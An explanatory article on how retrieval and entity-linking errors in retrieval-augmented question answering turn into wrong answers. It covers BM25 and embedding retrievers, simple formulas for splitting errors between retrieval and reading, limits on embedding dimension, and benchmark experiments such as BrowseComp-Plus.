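# How retrieval and entity-linking errors become wrong answers in language models

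## How retrieval-based question answering works and where it can go wrong

In retrieval-based question answering, a system searches a collection of documents, picks out a few passages, and passes them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes the answer. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG is useful because a language model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training and can state without retrieved text) ends where its training data ends and covers obscure subjects poorly, whereas anyone can update a document collection by adding a file.

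The system has two main parts. The retriever picks documents or passages from the collection for each query. The reader, which many papers call the "generator", is the language model that writes the answer from the question and the retrieved text. Either part can fail, and so can the smaller steps around them, including working out which person or thing the question is about.

For example, a user might ask "Where did Michael Jordan earn his doctorate?" and mean Michael I. Jordan, the computer scientist, who earned a PhD in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego. Most pages that contain the name are about the basketball player, who attended the University of North Carolina and earned a bachelor's degree in geography. The word "doctorate" points fairly clearly to the scientist, so whether the system answers correctly depends largely on whether that word affects which Jordan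 it selects.

### From a question to a few passages

The modern version of the design goes back to DrQA. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced the system, which searched about five million Wikipedia articles for answers. Its retriever returned five articles per question. Its reader, a small neural network by today's standards, scored short stretches of text in those articles and copied out the highest-scoring one.

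Later systems search smaller units. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and put the article's title at the front of each. The title helps a search for Michael Jordan find a chunk that opens "He received a PhD in cognitive science" and never gives his name. Larger chunks keep more of the context around a fact but make the fact itself harder to pick out.

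Errors can enter even at this stage, before anyone asks a question. Both teams removed Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, and Karpukhin and colleagues also removed tables and the summary boxes at the side of articles. A collection prepared that way has no page listing the various Michael Jordans and no box listing the scientist's degrees, so the evidence has to come from a sentence or two of ordinary prose.

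The system then builds an index, so that it need not read 21 million chunks for every question. The older kind of index works on keywords, and its standard scoring rule is BM25. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give the score of a text $d$ for a query $q$ in essentially this form:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

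The sum runs over the words that the query and text share. IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for rare words and small for common ones, $f(t,d)$ counts how often word $t$ occurs in the text, and $|d|/\text{avgdl}$ compares the text's length with the average. An engineer chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$. The fraction grows with repetition but soon levels off. With $k_1=1.2$ and a text of average length, one occurrence of "Jordan" counts 1.0, five count about 1.8 and fifty only about 2.1, so a basketball page gains little by repeating the name. The problem in the example is mismatched wording. If the scientist's passage has "PhD" where the question has "doctorate", the most informative word in the question adds nothing to the passage's score, and the passage is ranked against thousands of basketball passages on "Michael" and "Jordan" alone.

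Embeddings help a system find passages that answer a question in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a neural network computes it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Karpukhin and colleagues used one network for passages and another for questions, each producing 768 numbers, and scored each question-passage pair by the dot product of the two lists. In their example, the answer to "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" is in a passage about "the villain Sauron". An embedding index can find this passage by matching "bad guy" to "villain", while a keyword index has difficulty finding it.

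To train the networks, developers show them a question, one passage that answers it and several that don't, and adjust them until the right passage scores highest. The choice of wrong passages strongly affects how well this works. In one comparison on development data, Karpukhin and colleagues added for each question a passage that had a high BM25 score but didn't contain the answer. The share of questions with an answer in the top five passages rose from 55.8% to 65.8%. Passages that look relevant but don't answer the question, such as the basketball pages for the Jordan question, are called distractors.

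Embedding retrieval doesn't always beat keyword search. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the embedding retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a keyword method. On SQuAD, another standard question set, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the embedding retriever's 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that this is partly because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words. They also observed that keyword matching is more sensitive to highly selective terms. If the user had typed "Michael I. Jordan", the initial might have helped a keyword search more than an embedding search.

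Whichever index it uses, the retriever returns the $k$ best-scoring passages, often 20 to 100. Retrieval is usually measured by recall at $k$, which is either the share of questions for which the needed text is among the first $k$ results or the share of annotated documents found there. Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the passages before the top few go to the reader model. The reranker processes the question and passage together, so it can pick up connections that comparing separately computed representations misses. Because it needs the question, it can't be run over the whole collection in advance, so it scores only the retrieved passages.

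### From passages to an answer

DrQA's reader could only copy text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, replaced it with a model that writes freely, and their paper gave RAG its name. Their system computes an answer from each retrieved passage and weights it by the retriever's confidence in that passage. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and passages $z$:

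$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Under this formula, a retrieval error can produce a wrong answer even when the reader works well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever puts 0.9 of its weight on basketball passages and 0.1 on the passage about the scientist. From the basketball passages, the reader gives "North Carolina" a probability of 0.5 and never produces "San Diego". From the passage about the scientist, it gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.9 and never produces "North Carolina". The totals are 0.45 for "North Carolina" and 0.09 for "San Diego", so the system answers "North Carolina", which is wrong.

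The survey by Sunil and colleagues describes a simpler pipeline, which joins the question and the top $k$ passages into one prompt and has the language model write the answer. The model still weighs the passages against one another, but it does so internally, without an explicit formula.

A search agent is a language model that turns this single pass into a loop, issuing its own queries and reading the results until it answers. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the loop as a series of choices. At each step the model chooses to search with a query it has just written, reason about what it has, call some other tool, or stop. The result goes into a working memory that informs the next choice, and a fixed limit caps the number of steps. When the model stops, it writes the answer from whatever is in memory.

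For the Jordan question, the loop lets the model search again if the first search returns only basketball results. The model can add "computer scientist PhD" to the next query. But it bases that query on the first results, so it could just as well search for doctoral programmes at North Carolina. Mishra and colleagues count such compounding errors among the main risks of the design.

### Matching a name to one entry

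Some systems use a separate step to identify who a name refers to. They have to when the answer comes from a knowledge base, a database of entities and the relations between them, such as Wikidata or Freebase. To answer the Jordan question, the system finds the person's entry, then follows the relation that records where he studied. Entity linking is the task of finding the names in a text and matching each to one entry in the knowledge base.

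Entity linking begins with detecting names in the text. The system has to mark all of "Michael Jordan" as a name, because "Jordan" alone is also a country. Next it generates candidates, typically by looking the name up in a table of titles, aliases and spelling variants. For this name, the candidates might include the basketball player, the computer scientist, the actor Michael B. Jordan, an English goalkeeper and a racing driver. If the table lists the scientist only under "Michael I. Jordan", he won't be among the candidates, and the later ranking step can't select him. Candidate recall is the share of names whose correct entry is in the candidate list.

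Entity disambiguation means ranking the candidates and choosing one. A ranker can use how often the name refers to each candidate, and how well each candidate fits the surrounding words and the other entities in the text. Frequency overwhelmingly favours the basketball player. The surrounding words favour the scientist, but the question is only seven words long, and nearly all the useful context comes from the word "doctorate".

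The right answer may be that no entry matches. If the user means a local dentist named Michael Jordan, the linker should return no entry (a NIL prediction). Some systems do this when the best candidate's score falls below a threshold, and others add "none of these" to the list of candidates. The threshold is hard to set because the linker will match the dentist to the basketball star if it is too low, and will also reject the correct entry for the scientist Michael Jordan if it is too high.

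A system that searches plain text often has no entity linker. The passages that rank high and the ones the reader model uses still determine which person the answer is about, but the system keeps no record of that selection.

### Four ways to get the Jordan question wrong

Suppose the retriever fetches 100 passages and the passage about the scientist ranks 300th. The reader then receives only passages about basketball. It may answer "University of North Carolina", or it may abstain (decline to answer), for instance by stating that the sources do not mention a doctorate. It may also produce "San Diego" from parametric knowledge, and then the user will not find out that the search failed.

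If the passage instead ranks 40th, the retriever fetches it, but the reranker lifts it only to 12th and the reader receives the top five. The reader still doesn't see the passage, so its likely answers are the same as before. A better reranker or a longer list for the reader would fix this case, but neither would help with a passage at rank 300. A longer list may also improve accuracy only slightly. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues got 41.5% of answers right with 50 passages per question and 40.8% with ten.

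The system can also choose the wrong person. If the linker matches the name to the basketball player, the database lookup works correctly but returns North Carolina, which is true of him and not of the man in the question. The same error occurs in a text-based system when the reader model receives passages about both men and takes its answer from a passage about the wrong one.

The reader model can also misinterpret the right passage. Suppose one sentence says the scientist earned his bachelor's degree at Louisiana State, his master's at Arizona State and his PhD at San Diego, and a nearby line identifies him as a professor at Berkeley. If the model answers "Arizona State" or "Berkeley", it has found the right person but confused one relation with another.

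Most research sorts such cases into two groups. In a retrieval failure, the answer is wrong and the needed evidence never reached the reader, whether the passage was at rank 300 or rank 12. In a reading failure, the reader received the evidence but still gave a wrong answer. Some papers call these the "retrieval gap" and the "utilization gap", and finer schemes have as many as sixteen types. Choosing the wrong person can be either kind of failure, depending on whether the mistake kept the scientist's passage from the reader or the reader received the passage but didn't use it.

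### Scoring an answer and tracing its cause

The oldest scoring method is exact match. After minor clean-up, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation, the answer must equal the reference answer or it scores zero. The rule is easy to apply and reproducible, but harsh. If the reference is "University of California, San Diego", then "UC San Diego" is wrong. Chen and colleagues also used F1, which gives partial credit for shared words by combining precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). "UC San Diego" shares two of its three words with the five-word reference, for an F1 of 0.50. "University of California, Berkeley" shares three of its four, for an F1 of 0.67, so the wrong university scores higher than the right one.

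Because answers are free-form, many evaluations now use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. It should accept "UC San Diego" and reject "Berkeley", but it can make mistakes. Neither method evaluates the retrieved passages. "University of North Carolina" scores zero whether the passage about the scientist was not retrieved, ranked too low, passed over for one about the wrong man, or never in the collection.

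A correct answer does not show that retrieval worked. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions cases in which no retrieved document contained the answer, whereas a model that could only copy from those documents would have scored zero. They also list a language model that answered 34.5% of the full test correctly without retrieval, compared with 44.5% for their best system.

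DrQA scored 69.5% on SQuAD when it was given the right paragraph and 27.1% when it had to search Wikipedia. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) attributes the drop largely to the retriever, but the numbers that Chen and colleagues report don't settle the cause. Their retriever returned five articles per question, and at least one contained the answer string for 77.8% of the SQuAD questions. Failure to retrieve the string can therefore explain at most 22 of the 42 points lost. The other 20 or so were lost on questions where the string was somewhere in the five articles. Some of those may still be retrieval failures, because the string can appear in a page that doesn't answer the question. For example, one SQuAD question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had in the 17th century, and plenty of pages contain the answer, 32, by coincidence. The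 rest probably reflect how much harder it is to find a sentence in five whole articles than in one paragraph.

Tracing a wrong answer to the stage that caused it requires a record of the intermediate results: the passages retrieved, their order after reranking, the entity chosen if there was a linker, and the exact text given to the reader model. In a single-pass system, this record is usually enough to tell a retrieval failure from a reading failure. The two are harder to tell apart in a search agent, because misreading the first page can lead the agent to write a bad second query that fails to retrieve the evidence it needs.

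## How errors at each stage add up to a wrong answer

The accuracy of a system with a retriever and a reader depends on three numbers. Let $r$ be the chance that the needed evidence reaches the reader, $a$ the accuracy on questions where it does, and $b$ the accuracy on questions where it doesn't. A fraction $r$ of the questions belongs to the first group and $1-r$ to the second, so

$$\text{accuracy}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

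Everything that happens before reading, including reranking, goes into $r$.

In practice $b$ is above zero, as Lewis and colleagues found. The reader may have learned the answer in training, or it may guess correctly, especially when there are few possible answers. Sometimes the evidence was retrieved, but in a passage that the annotators never marked as a gold document. *R2-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets $b$ to zero for search agents by assuming that the answer must be wrong if a search returns none of the facts a query needs.

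von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the parts of this formula for 27 combinations of retriever, reader and question set. They counted retrieval as successful only if every annotated paragraph arrived. On FEVER, where the reader judges whether a claim is supported or refuted, their figures for Google's Gemma 3 with a retriever that merges keyword and embedding results work out to $a=0.94$ and $b=0.71$. On Natural Questions, where the answer is free text, the same pair gives $a=0.49$ and $b=0.15$. A coin flip would get about half of the FEVER claims right, so a high $b$ there is no surprise.

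Accuracy can exceed $r$ because $b$ is above zero. A perfect reader would score $r+(1-r)b$. In the FEVER case, the retriever delivered the evidence for 65.5% of claims, but Gemma 3 judged 86.4% of all claims correctly.

The formula counts an abstention as a wrong answer, which hides a large difference between readers. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two paragraphs of evidence, $b$ is about 0.25 for both Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. But when the evidence was incomplete, Apertus answered wrongly 71% of the time and Qwen3.5 only 29%, because Qwen3.5 abstained on nearly half of those questions.

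### Two meanings of "share of errors"

Suppose retrieval finds the evidence for 80% of questions ($r=0.8$), and the reader never abstains, answering correctly 90% of the time with the evidence ($a=0.9$) and 20% of the time without it ($b=0.2$). Accuracy is then $0.72+0.04=0.76$. The remaining 0.24 are wrong answers, 0.16 given without the evidence and 0.08 with it. A researcher who assigns each error to the first stage that failed would therefore attribute 67% of the errors to retrieval and 33% to reading.

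Another researcher might instead fix one stage and measure the gain. With perfect retrieval, accuracy rises to 0.90, a gain of 0.14. With perfect reading of whatever the retriever found, it rises to 0.84, a gain of 0.08. The remaining 0.02 needs both fixes, since the reader would fail on a tenth of the missed questions even with the evidence. In general:

- perfect retrieval gains $(1-r)(a-b)$
- perfect reading of what was retrieved gains $r(1-a)$
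- only both together gain the last $(1-r)(1-a)$

By this measure, better retrieval would remove 58% of the errors, not 67%. A researcher who attributes the rest to the reader will report 42% for reading, while the first researcher reported 33%, even though both measured correctly.

The gap between the two measures grows as the reader gets worse. The table below adds a case with a weaker reader and one calculated from the HotpotQA results for Qwen3.5 with the merged retriever. Errors in the HotpotQA column include abstentions.

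| | Worked case | Weaker reader | HotpotQA, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| $a$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| $b$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Errors that lacked the evidence | 67% | 33% | 89% |
| Errors that perfect retrieval would remove | 58% | 17% | 48% |

On HotpotQA, 89% of errors were retrieval failures, but perfect retrieval would remove fewer than half of the errors.

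The second figure assumes that $a$, measured on the questions where retrieval succeeded, would also hold for the questions it missed. It probably wouldn't hold exactly, because questions about obscure people or with unusual wording are hard to search for and may also be hard for the reader to answer. If the reader in the worked case got only 70% of the missed questions right once it had the evidence, perfect retrieval would raise accuracy to 0.86, a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.14.

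$b$ also differs from the accuracy the model would have with retrieval switched off, because the model is reading irrelevant passages and the missed questions are not a random sample. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) points out that retrieval can lower accuracy when the model already knows most of the answers. With the numbers above, retrieval helps only on kinds of question where the model alone would score below 0.76.

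### Questions that need several documents or several searches

Suppose a user asks for the founding date of the university where the computer scientist Michael Jordan earned his doctorate. The system needs a page about him and a page about the university. If it finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the other, it finds both with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. With the same $a$ and $b$ as before, accuracy drops from 0.76 to 0.65. For a question that needs four documents, $r$ drops to 0.41 and accuracy to 0.49.

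These errors are rarely independent, though. If recall is 0.8 for each document, a system could find both anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time. In a single search, passages about Jordan can fill the top of the list and push out the page about the university, which puts the true figure below the product of the recalls. With a search agent, the true figure tends to be above the product, because the agent can hardly search for the university until it has learned which one it was. Suppose the first search succeeds 80% of the time, and the second succeeds 80% of the time after a successful first search and 10% of the time otherwise. The agent then finds both pages 64% of the time. Overall recall for the second page is 0.66, so multiplying the two recalls would give 0.53.

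von Däniken and colleagues found both paragraphs for only 15% to 22% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the retriever, compared with 46% to 66% success on FEVER, where most claims need one. The number of paragraphs can't be the whole reason, because Natural Questions also needs only one and reached just 24% to 35%.

Extra searches give an agent extra chances to find the evidence, and also extra chances to go wrong. *SagaScale* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of questions about full-length novels, includes a simple model of this. At each step the system answers correctly with probability $a_s$, answers wrongly with probability $e_s$, or recognises that it can't answer yet and searches again. If these probabilities stay the same and there is no limit on steps, the final accuracy is

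$$a_s+(1-a_s-e_s)\,a_s+(1-a_s-e_s)^2a_s+\dots=\frac{a_s}{a_s+e_s}$$

A system with $a_s=0.5$ and $e_s=0.1$ improves from 50% accuracy with one search to 83% with many. An overconfident system with the same $a_s$ but $e_s=0.4$ reaches only 56%. Repeated searching therefore helps mainly when the model can detect that it lacks the evidence.

The model assumes that each step is independent of the ones before, which is optimistic. Questions still open after three searches are likely to be harder than average, and Zhang and colleagues describe agents that get stuck in a cycle of failed retrieval and flawed reasoning. In the worst case, where no later step can repair an earlier mistake, even a 95% success rate per step means that only 60% of ten-step searches and 36% of twenty-step searches finish without an error. Agents that check their results and backtrack should do better.

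### Linking a name to the right entry

For entity linking the product is exact. The share of names linked correctly, among those that have an entry in the knowledge base, is

$$\text{linking accuracy}=\text{candidate recall}\times\text{selection accuracy}$$

Multiplying candidate recall by selection accuracy requires no independence assumption, because selection accuracy is by definition measured only on names whose correct entry is in the candidate list. Unlike $r$, candidate recall is a ceiling on linking accuracy. If the system also has to detect the names, the product must include the share it detects.

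Improving one factor can worsen the other. A longer list raises candidate recall but gives the ranker more wrong entries to choose from. If candidate recall rises from 0.90 to 0.95 but selection accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.84, their product falls from 0.81 to about 0.80. Tests that report only one of the factors, usually on a fixed candidate list, can't show this tradeoff.

A wrong link doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If the user asks which country Michael Jordan is a citizen of, the entries for the scientist and the basketball player both give the United States. So linking accuracy is part of $r$ in the first formula, and $b$ is again above zero.

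### Whether embeddings limit what a retriever can find

Some researchers have asked whether part of the loss in $r$ is unavoidable for retrievers that represent each text by a single vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a limit exists. They consider $n$ documents, each a vector of length one with $d$ numbers, and require that for every possible set of $k$ documents some query puts exactly those $k$ on top. The lowest score in the set must also beat the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$. Then

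$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

To prove this, take two different sets, where the first contains a document $i$ that the second lacks and the second contains a document $j$ that the first lacks. The first set's query must score $i$ above $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the second set's query must do the reverse, so the two query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. A sphere in $d$ dimensions can hold only a limited number of points at that spacing, and each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ sets needs its own point.

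The bound is easy to meet for short result lists. With ten million documents and a score gap of 0.2, it requires at least 14 dimensions for pairs of documents, 61 for sets of ten, and 521 for sets of 100. Karpukhin and colleagues used embeddings with 768 dimensions.

The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the required gap. *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that $2k$ dimensions are enough for a collection of any size if any positive gap will do. But that gap can be far too small to use. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analysed a similar construction, and for pairs among 50,000 documents its formula guarantees a gap of only about $10^{-20}$, which is much smaller than the rounding errors.

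Some gaps are also too large to achieve at any dimension. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues proved that for large collections the gap can't exceed about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For sets of 100, that limit is 0.1, so the gap of 0.2 assumed in the figure of 521 is impossible. With a gap of 0.1, the formula of Weller and colleagues still gives a minimum of about 410 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues showed that to get close to the best possible gap for every set of $k$, the dimension must grow in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$, and that this growth is also enough. A thousandfold larger collection therefore needs only moderately longer vectors, which helps explain why embeddings of about 1,000 numbers work on huge collections.

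Weller and colleagues also tested real models on a dataset they built, called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a pool of 46, and nearly every pair in that pool is the answer to some query. The best single-vector model ranked 18.9% of the correct documents in its top 100, compared with 10.0% for Google's Gemini embeddings and 93.6% for BM25. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), ranked 54.8% in its top 100. Much of BM25's lead comes from words shared between queries and documents. On a 46-document version of the test, its score fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms.

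A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain these very poor scores. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed out that five dimensions are enough to represent LIMIT's correct answers exactly. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-document version with 12 dimensions when they adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text. The models they tested had at least 1,024 dimensions.

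S and colleagues attribute most of the failure to unfamiliar data, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. After further training on LIMIT-like data, their single-vector model's recall at 10 rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had also tried this and reached at most 2.8%, but they trained on items that didn't appear in the test, whereas S and colleagues split the test data at random. The extra training also reduced recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard web-search benchmark, by more than 40% for the single-vector model and by about 1% for the multi-vector one.

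*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly where the loss occurs. A good query vector usually exists, but the network that turns questions into vectors fails to produce it. Wikum and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed and used the known correct answers to search for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors would have given a recall of at least 95%. The networks rarely exceeded 50%, even after training on similar questions. On LIMIT, the larger of the two single-vector models learned the training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8% on new ones, although it had seen every correct document in training. A multi-vector model reached 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training method might narrow the gap between the best query vectors and those the networks produce.

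*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) treats embedding dimension as a larger cause of error. Its manual review of 500 failed product searches attributes 40.2% of them to embeddings with too few dimensions. Part of its evidence is that truncating trained vectors lowers recall. That test measures how a particular model distributes information across its dimensions, and a model trained from the start at the smaller size might do better.

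Single vectors do face a steep theoretical barrier for some queries. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied queries that combine several conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways, such as a request for a jacket that is red or blue and also waterproof or insulated. They constructed a family of such tasks in which the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. On their shopping benchmark, ANDOR, multi-vector models found about twice as many of the right products as single-vector models, even after both had received further training. This barrier matters little for a question like the one about Jordan's doctorate, which one passage can answer. It matters more for requests to find everything that meets a list of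 criteria, but using multiple vectors for those requests makes the index larger and each search requires more computation.

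## Experiments that replace the retriever or supply the right documents

Researchers can't tell from overall accuracy how much a system loses in retrieval, so they change the retrieval and measure the effect on the answers. Some experiments replace the retriever but keep the same reader, questions and document collection, to estimate the benefit of using another existing retriever. Oracle experiments skip the search and give the reader the gold documents, to estimate the benefit of perfect retrieval. Researchers count any errors that remain as reading failures.

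Both designs are older than today's search agents. In 2024, Krishna and colleagues introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each take several Wikipedia articles to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 41% of them correctly with no retrieval, 47% with articles retrieved by BM25, and 73% with all the right articles. That year, Li and colleagues found that systems with different retrievers fail on different questions.

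A difference in average accuracy can therefore hide both gains and losses on individual queries. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that in code search, embeddings did better overall but BM25 did better on 21% to 24% of queries. None of the classifiers or language models it tested could predict from the query when BM25 would do better.

### The same models with BM25 and with embeddings

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies both designs to search agents. It starts from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. Live web search relies on an undisclosed ranking method and pages that keep changing, so researchers can't change the retriever while keeping everything else the same. BrowseComp-Plus therefore replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

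To build it, they gave OpenAI's o3 each question together with its answer and asked for web pages that support every clue. Fourteen annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and looking for replacements. They kept only the 830 questions whose documents were sufficient context, meaning that the documents together contained enough information to answer the whole question.

The answer to one question is the title of a text on the science of bread-making. The clues are that the publication covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and that it has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The page with its abstract is a gold document because it contains the answer, while the authors' staff pages are only "evidence documents", which support the other clues. The average question has 6.1 evidence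 documents, of which 2.9 are gold. The collection also has about 76 distractors per question, found by searching Google for parts of the question.

Each agent could search any number of times, and each search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens. The table shows the percentage of final answers that GPT-4.1 judged correct. It includes a test without retrieval that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) added in the conference version. Qwen3-Embed-8B is an embedding retriever from Alibaba.

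| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | |
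| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | |

Every model was more accurate with the embedding retriever, by 6.5 to 22.4 points, and accuracy at most tripled. The retrievers differed by a much larger factor when Chen, Ma and colleagues entered the whole question as the query. BM25 put 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five and the embedding retriever put 14.5% there, about twelve times as many. But GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, and over a whole run it found 62% of the evidence with BM25 and 79% with embeddings. An agent can make up for much of a retriever's weakness by rewriting its queries, so swapping retrievers measures only the effect of the weakness that remains.

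Accuracy depended more on the model than on the retriever. With the same embeddings, GPT-5 answered twice as many questions correctly as GPT-4.1, a difference of 35 percentage points. Some of that lead may come from memory, since GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly without retrieval, and Chen, Ma and colleagues suspect that its training data included BrowseComp.

### How the result of a swap depends on the set-up

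Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, suspected that the BM25 runs had done badly because of their settings. The usual defaults, $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, suit short passages, but the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 5,200 words. With the default $k_1$, fifty occurrences of a word in a document of average length count about 1.9 times as much as one. Hsu and colleagues raised $k_1$ to 25, which increases that ratio to about 17, and set $b$ to 1, which corrects fully for document length. On a sample of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, these two changes raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. They chose the settings using questions from the benchmark, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

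GPT-5 with the tuned BM25 scored 74.6% on all 830 questions. The original runs, graded by the same judge, scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with embeddings, so embeddings no longer had an advantage. This doesn't prove that BM25 is just as good, because Hsu and colleagues also gave the agent longer result lists and tools for browsing them and opening documents, but didn't test the embedding retriever with the same tools.

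The tools probably account for much of the improvement. GPT-5 saw excerpts from 62.7% of the evidence documents, hardly more than the 61.7% in the original BM25 run, yet accuracy was 16 points higher. In the original set-up, an agent could also retrieve a gold document without seeing the answer. For 13.5% of questions, no gold document had the answer in its first 512 tokens. When Chen, Ma and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy with the same embedding retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

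The size of the collection also affects accuracy. Chen, Ma and colleagues added more than nine million web pages to their collection and tested Qwen3-32B again. Its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embeddings, so the gap shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 (about 14 questions). They suggest that BM25 improved because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is.

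*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports a much larger effect. It compared a single BM25 search with an agent that explores the raw files. With 1,144 documents, the agent scored about 87% and BM25 81%, a difference within sampling error. With 511,959 documents, the agent fell to 37% and BM25 only to 55%. The agent was still good at reading. On questions where each method found at least one gold document, the agent scored 85.9% and BM25 73.8%. But the agent found one for only 39% of questions, while BM25 did so for 72%. An agent that searched with BM25 instead scored 69%.

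Results on BrowseComp-Plus have improved a lot since August 2025. Tevatron, a retrieval software project, hosts the official table, which has entries up to February 2026 and a top accuracy of 80%. Newer models listed with both BM25 and embeddings still score higher with embeddings. GLM-4.7, for example, scored 50% with embeddings and 33% with BM25. In August, gpt-oss-120B scored 44% with embeddings and 29% with BM25. In December, it made more than twice as many searches and scored 57% with embeddings and 44% with BM25, so the longer search brought BM25 up to the earlier embedding result.

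In March, LightOn (2026) reported 87.6% with its own small multi-vector retriever. Hsu and colleagues reached 83.1% in May with BM25 and GPT-5.5. In November, *CORE* (2026) raised the open model Tongyi-DeepResearch from 62.6% to 80.1% by changing how the model searched and managed its context, while keeping the same passage index. A year earlier, Tongyi-DeepResearch had scored 34% with BM25 and 44% with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

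### When the reader gets the evidence directly

In an oracle experiment, Chen, Ma and colleagues put all the evidence documents for a question into the prompt, including those that didn't contain the answer. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. The annotators checked its errors, about 54 questions, and confirmed that the documents supported the right answers. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%, and 50 of its roughly 139 errors occurred because the documents were too long for its context window.

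Supplying the evidence removed 90% of the errors that GPT-4.1 had made with embeddings. Chen, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of how much a perfect retriever would help. But the experiment also spares a search agent from having to write queries, follow up clues and decide when to stop. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, and each search returned five documents, so even a perfect retriever could not have given it the average question's six evidence documents. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points with embeddings and by 10 with the evidence supplied. Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that open models read almost as well as proprietary ones and mainly have trouble using the search tool.

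An oracle experiment also removes the distractors, which can make reading easier. In the notation of the previous section, the evidence reaches the reader with probability $r$, and the reader's accuracy is $a$ with the evidence and $b$ without it. Let $a^*$ be its accuracy when it gets the right documents and nothing else. The gain from the oracle is then

$$a^*-\big[r\,a+(1-r)\,b\big]=(1-r)(a^*-b)+r\,(a^*-a)$$

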